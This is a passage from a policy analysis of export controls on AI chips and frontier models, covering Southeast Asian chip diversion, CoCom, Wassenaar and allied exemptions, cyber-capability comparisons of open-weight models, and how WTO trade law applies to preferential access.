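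Vietnam wants to leave D:1. In February 2026 its government announced that President Trump had promised to "instruct the relevant agencies" to remove it from the American control list, according to Malay Mail's *Trump says US to remove Vietnam from tech export control list* (2026). Vietnam was still asking to be removed in June, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026). If it succeeds, and BIS does not list it in some other way, companies could ship advanced chips to Vietnam, which shares a land border with China, without a destination licence.

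### What ASEAN's agreements require

ASEAN's goods agreement limits members' power to ban or ration trade with one another, subject to exceptions that include security. It does not give them a common policy on exporting sensitive technology. The agreement does not require Philippine customs officers, for example, to check whether a server bound for Malaysia has an American re-export licence. Its rules of origin hardly matter for such a server, because the larger ASEAN economies already admit most computer equipment duty-free from any member of the World Trade Organization.

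The ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in force since 2021, makes it easier to use chips in another member state over a network. Its members agree to work towards removing barriers to information crossing borders. They also agree, subject to their own laws, not to require companies from other member states to locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. A Malaysian hospital that cannot buy chips at home could therefore rent them from a data centre in Manila. The American rule would also allow this, because the hospital is not a restricted customer. But the agreement does not oblige the data centre to accept the hospital, or to find out who ultimately owns its other customers.

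ASEAN governments announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded a broader Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they planned to sign in 2026. Its agenda covers digital trade, payments, data flows and cooperation on new technologies such as AI, but not export licensing. ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance, published in 2024, concerns the responsible use of AI rather than access to it.

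Because ASEAN has no common external policy, each member can make its own arrangement with the United States. Malaysia did so in its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Article 5.2 deals with alignment with American export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*. An opposition member of parliament asked whether a separate article, on restrictions against third countries, could force Malaysia to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. The trade ministry has said that Malaysia would have to act under that article only on matters of shared concern. Neither article binds the Philippines or Vietnam, so closer alignment by Malaysia could give traders more reason to go through its neighbours.

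### Malaysia's permits and disclosure rules

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips or ships them through the country. The requirement depends on a chip's origin, so equally powerful Chinese chips are not covered. Importers need no permit. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, the trade ministry says Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account.

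Malaysia therefore controls chip exports without a complete record of imports. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the US government for a buyer list. Without one, customs officers have trouble telling whether a server that should be in Johor has left the country.

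The permit also does not cover remote use. If Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor for Alibaba, as the New York Times reported, no chip had to leave Malaysia, so the company needed no permit for the arrangement. Malaysia's rule addresses smuggling, while the American rule also covers a Chinese company's use of chips that stay where they are.

Johari plans to close part of the gap by requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only GPUs under US export controls, and that the ministry will also use it to collect information about customers. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. American licences for existing services are due in mid-February, so operators will probably have to identify their Chinese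 customers to BIS before Malaysian law requires them to tell their own government.

Electricity figures will be of limited help. A chip's power use varies with its model and workload. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. A sudden fall in consumption might mean that servers had gone missing or that a customer had finished a project. Serial numbers and inspections would be better evidence, but Johari did not say whether the law would provide for either.

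### The evidence on diversion

Several criminal cases support the suspicion that chips pass through Southeast Asia on their way to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the prosecutors, 400 A100 chips reached China before investigators stopped two further shipments.

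Malaysian officials have given mixed accounts. On 12 November 2026, Johari acknowledged that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. He also said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. The next day, his ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia unlawfully.

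The US government then put Speedmatrix and another Malaysian company, MSFusion, on its Entity List over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips, as Lowyat.NET reported in *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue*. Officials can add a company to that list without proving anything in court. Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and six individuals, including whether servers declared for Malaysia went on to other countries. Singapore's authorities complained that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts earlier in the inquiry.

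These cases show a plausible route but give little indication of how many chips have taken it. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether American enforcement is working. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. That fits the Southeast Asian cases, but the Florida defendants allegedly got their chips inside the United States, so uniform rules across ASEAN would not have been enough to stop them.

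The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is just as hard to measure. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. But Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that Western companies dominate the largest cloud operations and mostly use the capacity themselves. He had an interest in reassuring investors. Both accounts could be right, since the 1.4 gigawatts includes ordinary data centres with no advanced AI chips.

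The uncertainty is already hurting honest buyers. Nvidia reportedly told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with its chips, to suspend shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three other Southeast Asian countries. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumed that data centres were disrupted for six months and that developers postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction.

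### Where the comparison with origin fails

An importer whose product fails a test of origin pays the ordinary tariff, while a customer that fails a test under export-control law may get no chips at all. Importers who want a lower tariff gather evidence of origin and give it to customs, but restricted customers benefit from hiding their identity, so chip suppliers have to look for evidence of it themselves.

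Origin rules also stop mattering once customs has cleared the goods. The Thai buyer of a Malaysian fan can sell it to anyone or use it for any purpose without owing more duty. American controls continue to apply to a chip after its sale, as Morrison Foerster notes. A&O Shearman adds that sellers must warn recipients that they will need authorisation if they later put the chips to a restricted use. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

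Local work can change a product's origin. A fan made in Malaysia from Chinese parts can count as Malaysian if the factory adds enough value. But building an American chip into a server there does not remove US export controls on the chip.

ASEAN's members negotiated their rules of origin together, but the United States decides who may use its chips. Trade agreements on services often treat a foreign-owned company as local if it does substantial business in a member country. If ASEAN adopted that test for AI, the Thai subsidiary of a Chinese group could count as Thai throughout Southeast Asia, though US chip rules would still treat it as Chinese.

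## Technology-control regimes: shared lists and national licences

From 1950 to 1994, the Western allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris that had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on what to control, but companies applied to their own governments for licences. Later arrangements have kept this division of work, but they differ in how much influence one government has over another's licences and in how they treat re-exports to third countries.

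| Arrangement | Members | Trigger | Who decides | Re-exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | 17 by the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Sale of a listed item to a communist country | The exporter's government and, for sensitive items, every other member | The buyer's government certified that it would control onward sales; American goods also needed US permission |
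| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states, including Russia but not China | Export of a listed item | The exporter's government alone | Each state's own law |
| Russia controls, since 2022 | The United States and nearly forty partners | Export of a restricted item to Russia or Belarus | Each government alone; Washington decides which partners to excuse from its extraterritorial rules | Partners license many of their own products without US approval; American-made goods still need it |
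| US exception for equivalent controls, since 2024 | Countries on a US list, item by item | Export of certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items | The United States | Free among listed countries; others may need a US licence |
| AUKUS defence-trade exemption, since 2024 | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Transfer of most defence items between approved users | Each government for its own items | Free among approved users; American items need US approval to go further |

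### CoCom's veto

A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland in 1985 had to apply to the French government, which could refuse on its own. If the government favoured the sale, its delegate asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. Governments could approve less sensitive exports themselves and report them afterwards.

The veto gave the United States a say over sales by companies outside its jurisdiction. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States refused for most of the 1980s to agree to exceptions for the Soviet Union, so European and Japanese companies lost sales that their own governments might have allowed.

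CoCom could veto only the exports that members submitted to it. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet navy with machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. The companies had described the equipment as a simpler model, so the committee in Paris never received a request for an exception. CoCom could not impose penalties itself, and in 1988 the US Congress imposed sanctions on the companies.

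Members also had no right to buy from one another. In the mid-1960s the United States held up sales of powerful American computers to France's atomic energy commission to avoid helping the French nuclear weapons programme. France belonged to CoCom but could not appeal there. Partly in response, it launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build its own computer industry. In a CoCom for frontier models, Britain could veto the release of an American model to China, but it would likewise be unable to do anything in the committee if the United States stopped supplying Britain.

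### Consensus at Wassenaar

Experts from Wassenaar's member states negotiate changes to its lists during the year, and a plenary meeting, usually in December, adopts the changes that no state objects to. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides every export licence application itself. If Germany denies a licence for one of the more sensitive items and Italy later approves an essentially identical sale, Italy has to tell the other members, but they cannot stop the sale.

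According to CSIS, adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. CSIS considers consensus unfeasible on anything with geopolitical implications while Russia is a member. The founding document also provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so a control aimed only at China would break its terms even if Russia left.

The other members have responded by coordinating without Russia, an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". They agree on which items to control, and each government then controls them under its national law. In 2023, for example, Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to restrict exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The EU later copied several such national controls into its common list.

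This avoids the Russian veto, but the participants don't have to start on the same day, and Chinese buyers stocked up during the delay before the Dutch and Japanese controls. The governments also have different powers. The March 2025 CSIS survey found that allies' end-use controls were limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the possible exception of the EU. An ally wanting to copy the American rule of November 2026, which covers ordinary commercial rentals of chips to Chinese companies, might therefore need new legislation.

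The export-control specialists Wolf and Weinstein want allied countries to create an additional regime, because the existing ones cannot deal with current security and human rights concerns. They expect this to take many years, and propose that the allies meanwhile agree on the legal powers and resources that every national export-control agency should have. Such an agreement would do more to control access to AI than another list, since a customer who uses a model over a network never receives a listed item.

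The United States, unlike most of its allies, already has a power that suits services better. Its "U.S. Persons Rule" restricts what American citizens and companies do, even when no controlled item is involved. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the rule to require licences for Americans who supported advanced chip production in China.

### How American rules reach foreign products

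In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and Washington lifted the sanctions within months. The United States now relies on two broader tests of a foreign product's connection to American technology.

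The de minimis rule is based on what the product contains:

US share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the foreign product × 100

American content counts as controlled if it would need a US licence to go to the same destination by itself. For most destinations, a foreign-made product comes under US export law if controlled content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few countries under near-total embargo. For example, a Swedish machine that sells for $2 million and contains $400,000 of controlled American parts has a share of 20 per cent, so its maker could send it to most countries without a US licence but would need one for Iran. For some sensitive products, the limit is zero.

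Foreign-direct-product rules control products based on how they were made. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, but the factory probably uses American design software and production equipment. Each rule specifies which American technology triggers it and which destinations or buyers it covers. When BIS applied such a rule to Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying the company, although Taiwan had not banned the sales.

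In December 2024, BIS went further and claimed authority over certain foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of American-origin integrated circuits. It treated chips made with American machines as American in origin, and CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world is made with such machines. A company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by replacing American suppliers with Korean ones.

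BIS exempted equipment exported from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan. In an exempted country, national officials decide whether companies may sell. In October 2023 the United States set the de minimis limit at zero for some older lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML if they were going to advanced chip factories in China, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Netherlands introduced its own control in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

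The Dutch control let the Netherlands take account of its own intelligence and foreign policy and spared ASML from following two sets of rules, but it did not reopen the Chinese market. Allies may therefore resent the exemption being presented as a reward, since it relieves them of a burden that the United States imposed.

China has begun to copy the method, and CSIS notes that recent changes to Chinese law allow export controls with extraterritorial effect. In October 2025, Beijing announced that some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences, though it suspended the requirement the next month. If China and the United States both enforce such rules, a US exemption will no longer be enough for a German company to license its products at home.

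### The coalition against Russia

The United States used exemptions on a large scale after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It required licences for a wide range of technology going to Russia, including goods made abroad with American technology. It then exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. The original list of exempt countries included the EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

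South Korea was not initially on the US list of exempt countries, and its manufacturers feared that they would need American permission to sell electronics to Russia. The Korean government announced stricter controls, and the United States added the country to the list in early March. Korean companies could then send many Korean-made goods to Russia with only the Korean government's permission. The exemption did not remove US control over American-made parts, so the Korean government could not authorise their export on its own.

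The coalition formed within weeks because the United States could exempt partners from its controls without anyone else's consent, and because the partners shared a strong reason to act. Wassenaar, by contrast, can take years to add one item. The partners have since agreed on a common list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons, identified by customs code. Despite this agreement, Russia has continued to obtain Western chips re-exported through China, Turkey and other countries outside the coalition.

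A similar coalition around frontier AI would be harder to build. Governments could compare their lists of goods banned for export to Russia line by line, but they have no accepted measure of when a model is dangerous, and only a few of them have a developer whose releases they could control.

### Standing exemptions for close allies

In September 2024 BIS imposed a nearly worldwide licence requirement on certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and metal 3D printers. It also created an exception called "Implemented Export Controls" for countries that had introduced equivalent controls. Eligibility depends on the item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not 3D printers can qualify only for quantum computers. Companies can also send eligible items from one qualifying country to another. The exception did not initially cover AI chips.

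A government can see from this exception what it has to do. The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule gave no such guidance, and Poland was in a lower tier than Germany even though both applied the same EU export list. But BIS decides whether another country's control is equivalent, and no outside body can review its decision.

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has a separate exemption for military technology. Congress made the exemption conditional on Australia and the United Kingdom having export-control systems comparable to America's. In 2024 Australia passed a law restricting the transfer of some defence technology to foreign nationals inside Australia, with exemptions for British and American recipients, among others. The restriction resembles the American deemed-export rule. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024,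 and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

An approved Australian company can now receive most American defence technology without a licence. It still needs a licence for items on an excluded list, and it needs American approval before passing any of the technology to, say, a German partner. Australia now has easier trade with two allies but more paperwork when it works with some other countries.

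Neither exemption would have protected Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The AUKUS exemption covers defence items licensed by the State Department, while the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for every destination, including Britain and Australia. A standing exemption therefore helps with published rules of the type it covers, but it does not prevent the United States from imposing a new restriction by letter.

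The November 2026 chip rule offers allies less. If Malaysia improves its export controls, a Malaysian company's licence application may go better, but the company will not get the exclusion that American-owned recipients have.

### Who pays for a common control

Allies that agree China should not have a technology can still lose very different amounts by withholding it. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs for the controls to last. Park reasons that Washington cannot substantially slow China without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Many of these companies depend heavily on Chinese customers. When Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, some of its policymakers and business leaders feared both lost sales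 and Chinese retaliation.

CSIS reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands openly threatened retaliation, warning that "China won't just swallow this". Park adds that uncertainty about US policy makes the controls harder to justify. A Japanese minister who has asked a company to give up Chinese customers will struggle to defend that decision if the United States then lets Nvidia sell AI chips to China.

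Fair compensation for an ally that joins the controls depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the ally's companies earn $900 million a year from selling restricted equipment to China, and American extraterritorial rules would block two-thirds of those sales whether or not the ally cooperated. By joining, the ally loses $900 million a year compared with a world without controls, but only $300 million compared with staying out. The ally will ask for compensation based on the larger figure, and Washington will prefer the smaller one. Both figures shrink over time if Chinese manufacturers learn to make the equipment themselves.

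In CoCom's early years, the United States could use aid to influence European governments' export policies. They needed American aid, and a 1951 law threatened to cut it off for countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Access to markets is the more likely incentive now. *South Korea should choose friends over foes for semiconductor production* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that South Korea should restrict technologies with military potential because its position as a trusted partner would give it more access to allies' markets. ITIF expects this access to offset the possible loss of exports to China only gradually. Companies that lose those exports may not be able to wait, so market access would probably have to come with loans, purchase guarantees or other help in the first years.

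Park's argument applies best to countries that make something China needs. A country that mainly buys AI has few sales to China to lose, but following American rules can still lose it data-centre investment or customers. The United States could compensate it more cheaply by promising chips or continued use of a model. A government that remembers June 2026 would place little value on that promise unless the promise also limited how the United States could withdraw the chips or model access.

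### Substitutes from outside the group

CoCom's members worried that neutral Sweden, Switzerland and Austria could sell or pass on technology the committee had restricted. In the 1980s the United States persuaded the three countries to tighten their controls, partly by offering easier access to American goods. It has no comparable arrangement with China, whose companies publish the weights of their leading models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, allies cannot make that model scarce by agreeing not to sell their own models.

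It then matters how good the substitute is. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model on a simulated attack against a corporate network as well as on the browser tasks described earlier. The attack has 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the browser tasks, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models.

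UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They are hard to apply to real attacks because the test network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. As on the browser tasks, the American models ran without their usual safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Chinese model may therefore be closer to the public versions of its American rivals than the scores suggest.

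A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, appeared in August. CAISI published an assessment of it on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. CAISI's parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a longer lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

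AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the earlier GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. CAISI (2026) compared the same model's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Source | Abilities compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
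| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | NIST, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are based on when a closed model with similar scores was released, so they do not predict when an open-weight model will match today's best. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed, but it warns that this narrowing does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

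Some evidence suggests that they are getting close. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is only rough.

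The most favourable result for open-weight models comes from A Security, an Israeli company that planted vulnerabilities in web applications and gave each model the same leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the vulnerabilities per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. The best closed model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86 per cent. A Security compared five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but none from Anthropic, so the test provides little evidence about the most restricted systems. It does show that, for some useful security work, a foreign customer can already do as well with weights it can download as with the closed models tested.

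Under Section 4817, one of the two US legal powers cited in the Anthropic letter, the government must consider foreign development of a technology when it identifies the technology as emerging, and whether controls would effectively limit its spread. The government would have to explain what it expected a restriction on Fable 5 to deny people who could use a Chinese model instead, though the tests do not prove that the restriction was pointless.

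### Why a short lead may still matter

Restricting a model still gives defenders time, even if a substitute arrives four months later. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This is a good reason to restrict a dangerous model for a limited period, but a weaker reason to keep the restriction after an open-weight model has caught up.

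Defenders have to be able to use the model during that period. If an American utility can search its software for weaknesses with a restricted model and a Dutch utility cannot, the Dutch utility gains only more time to work with older tools. The June order cut off allied defenders as well as possible attackers. A group of allies could get more from the same lead by giving access to selected defenders in every member country while excluding the general public.

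The group might also lengthen the lead by restricting chips, because users still need hardware to run published weights. Woodward and Rogoyski give Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, these would take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold one copy.

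That is too expensive for most individuals, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. It is also far below the November 2026 rule's threshold of 758 H100s. Chip controls can limit how many copies of the model someone runs and how quickly they train a successor, but are unlikely to stop a determined attacker from running it at all.

Chatham House argues that an adversary would find it harder to evade restrictions on several layers at once, including limits on the queries foreign users may send to a model through the cloud. This requires allies to use a shared system. If a Japanese provider blocks a suspicious customer without a Canadian provider knowing, the customer can switch to the Canadian provider in minutes. Providers would have to exchange information about customers, which raises privacy problems that a list of machine tools does not.

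Restrictions can also leave the group knowing less about who is doing what. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who lose access without a supervised alternative move to foreign providers, informal channels or models they run themselves. An American developer can monitor a foreign account and close it if the user starts planning an attack, but nobody can do that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server. Much of Gomes's evidence concerns chip smuggling and employees' use of prohibited AI tools, so it does not show how many customers would switch after a ban on a particular model. It still supports offering supervised access to ordinary foreign customers, since they have the least reason to hide and the most reason to look for another supplier.

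## Whether world trade law permits preferential access

Suppose Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to supply one another freely with AI chips and frontier models while requiring licences for exports to everyone else. Other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), such as China, Brazil and Malaysia, could complain of discrimination. They would have a strong case about the chips, unless a security exception applied. Their case about the models would be much weaker, because WTO rules on services do little to stop a state from restricting its own companies' exports.

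### Chips as goods

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods, including chips and servers. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to like goods bound for every other member. The article covers export formalities as well as tariffs. On a literal reading, the United States breaches it if an H100 can go to London without a licence but needs one for São Paulo. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, likewise thinks that controls on AI chips could violate the norm of non-discrimination.

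Equal treatment alone would not make the scheme lawful. Article XI prohibits members from restricting exports to one another through quotas, licences or other measures. It permits export taxes, but the US Constitution forbids them. Requiring restrictive licences for exports to both London and São Paulo would end the discrimination but still breach Article XI. The article allows temporary restrictions to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product, but this exception does not cover a government that withholds chips for fear of how the buyer will use them. Even where a member may restrict exports, Article XIII requires it to restrict them similarly for all destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which capped Poland's imports but not Germany's, raised problems under all three articles.

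Under the reasoning of a 1988 GATT panel ruling on chips, a government can breach Article XI with informal requests or slow export licensing. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its chipmakers from selling abroad below cost. The Japanese government monitored export prices and pressed companies to comply, but no law forbade exports below cost. The European Economic Community (EEC) complained, and the panel found that this pressure amounted to an export restriction. The panel also objected to delays of up to three months in licensing chip exports to countries other than the United States.

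The GATT applies less clearly once chips are abroad. When a reseller in Taiwan needs an American re-export licence to ship a server to Malaysia, the United States is restricting an export from another territory, and it is unclear whether Article XI covers that. No chips cross a border when a Frankfurt data centre changes its customers. A complaint about the November 2026 rule would therefore be strongest if it concerned chips leaving the United States.

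### The exception for customs unions and free-trade areas

Article XXIV lets members of a customs union or free-trade area treat one another better than outsiders. They must eliminate duties and "other restrictive regulations of commerce" on substantially all the trade between them in their own products, and they must not use the agreement to raise barriers against other WTO members. The WTO's *Article XXIV Territorial Application* records decades of argument about what these rules mean.

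Governments have never agreed on how much trade is "substantially all". In 1957 the EEC's founders proposed 80 per cent, but other governments refused to fix a figure. In 1960 critics of the European Free Trade Association objected that it left out most agricultural trade, and said that even 90 per cent coverage would not excuse omitting a major sector. The association's members replied that the article requires them to free substantially all trade, not substantially all products. The working party that heard the argument could not settle it.

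An agreement on AI alone would fail on any of these readings. If three countries trade $500 billion of goods among themselves each year, including $60 billion of chips and servers, an agreement that frees trade only in chips and servers covers 12 per cent of the total. The article's free-trade requirement also applies only to products that originate in the member countries. Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips, so an H100 shipped from California to London may not count as a product of any of the three members.

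Governments can make a trade agreement covering a single sector if they extend its benefits to WTO members that do not join. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, for example, participants removed tariffs on computers and semiconductors for every WTO member, including those that had not signed. A group formed to keep chips from outsiders cannot meet this condition.

An existing free-trade area looks more promising. The United States, Mexico and Canada have already freed most of their trade, so Washington could exempt Canadian buyers from a chip licence and cite Article XXIV. A complainant would then invoke *Turkey–Textiles*. When Turkey formed a customs union with the European Community in 1996, it introduced quotas on Indian textiles and clothing to match the Community's own. In 1999 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, held that a member using Article XXIV as a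 defence must show two things:

- it introduced the measure upon the formation of a customs union that fully meets the article's conditions; and
- it could not have formed the union without the measure.

Turkey failed the second part of the test. It argued that the Community would otherwise have left textiles, which made up 40 per cent of Turkey's exports there, out of the union. The Appellate Body answered that Turkey could have used certificates of origin to distinguish its own textiles from Indian ones.

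That test probably applies to free-trade areas too, although the case concerned a customs union. A chip exemption introduced in 2026 would have difficulty meeting it, because the North American agreement had already worked without one for six years. Washington would have a stronger case if it presented the exemption as removing a barrier inside the area, which Article XXIV encourages, and defended the restriction on outsiders separately.

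Canada took a similar position before a GATT working party in 1991. Another government had argued that a country restricting exports because of short supply must restrict them for everyone, including its free-trade partners. Canada replied that export controls were among the regulations that free-trade partners could eliminate for one another. The next year, a panel observed that GATT members had repeatedly discussed, but never resolved, whether Article XXIV allows non-tariff preferences.

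Article XXIV is also unclear about security controls between partners. Paragraph 8 lists the restrictions they may keep, which are those permitted by Articles XI to XV and XX, but it omits Article XXI, the security exception. On a literal reading, an American security licence requirement for chips going to Canada would count against the duty to free substantially all trade. In 1957 the EEC's founders argued that the list could not be exhaustive, since no one could seriously deny members the use of Article XXI. They were probably right, because Article XXI begins "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", and Article XXIV is part of the Agreement. In any case, chips make up too small a share of most countries' trade for one licence requirement to endanger a free-trade area's legal status.

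A group that could not use Article XXIV could ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO waived Articles I, XI and XIII for participants in the Kimberley Process, which agree to trade rough diamonds only with one another to stop rebel groups from financing wars with them. This is a close precedent for a group that shares a dangerous product among approved members. But the Kimberley Process is open to any country willing and able to meet its requirements, and it was not aimed at a major WTO member. Because the WTO normally decides by consensus, China could obstruct a waiver for a scheme designed to exclude it.

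### Use of a model as a service

A customer who uses a model hosted in another country is probably buying a computer service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply instead of the GATT. It is less certain which agreement covers downloaded weights, because WTO members have not settled whether products delivered electronically are goods or services.

In *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, Adlung (2014) finds that the GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI. In a sector where a state has made no specific commitments, it may ban all trade as long as it treats foreign suppliers equally. The equal-treatment rule in GATS Article II protects other members' services and service suppliers, but not their customers. On this reading, the United States could let Anthropic serve customers in Britain and forbid it to serve customers in Brazil without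 breaching Article II.

Under Article XVI, states also make market access commitments for individual sectors. These too protect only foreign services and suppliers. Two panels, in *Mexico–Telecoms* (2004) and *China–Electronic Payment Services* (2012), said that a commitment to let foreign companies set up locally can include the right to export from there. If Mistral served a model worldwide from a subsidiary in Virginia, a US limit on its foreign sales could breach an American commitment. The same limit on Anthropic would not, so a foreign-owned developer could have more protection from American export restrictions than an American one.

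The text supports this reading well, but no WTO panel has decided a case about a state that restricted its own suppliers of AI. The GATS defines trade in services as supply from one member's territory into another's, but does not specify whether a commitment concerns the exporter or the importer. WTO guidelines for drafting commitments describe cross-border supply from the importer's side. Adlung found no commitment in which a government had expressly reserved the right to restrict exports. He suggests that governments did not foresee a need to do so, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought the agreement allowed.

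Foreign companies that need a model for their own business may have a better claim. The GATS covers measures "affecting" trade in services, and the Appellate Body reads that word broadly. Suppose the US government let selected American banks use a restricted model but excluded a German-owned bank in New York because of its ownership. The EU could argue that the United States had breached its national treatment commitments by putting a foreign supplier of banking services at a disadvantage. That claim would be new, and the EU would have to show that the model mattered to the bank's competitive position.

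Article II is a greater problem for states that buy AI. If the United States required Malaysia to shut out Chinese AI services in return for American models and Malaysia complied, Malaysia would be discriminating between foreign suppliers, which the article forbids, but the United States might not be in breach itself.

| | Chips under the GATT | Network use under the GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring some export destinations | Article I generally forbids it | Article II appears to allow it |
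| Restricting exports by domestic companies | Article XI generally forbids it | No general prohibition |
| Exception for economic groups | Article XXIV: substantially all trade in goods | Article V: substantial coverage of service sectors |
| Security exception | Article XXI | Article XIV *bis* |

An AI-only agreement between buyers would not qualify under Article V of the GATS, which requires the parties to cover a substantial range of service sectors and to remove substantially all discrimination between one another in those sectors. Article VII makes it easier for states to recognise one another's licences and certificates. A group could accept each member's safety certificates for AI services, provided it gave other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join.

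### Who judges a security claim

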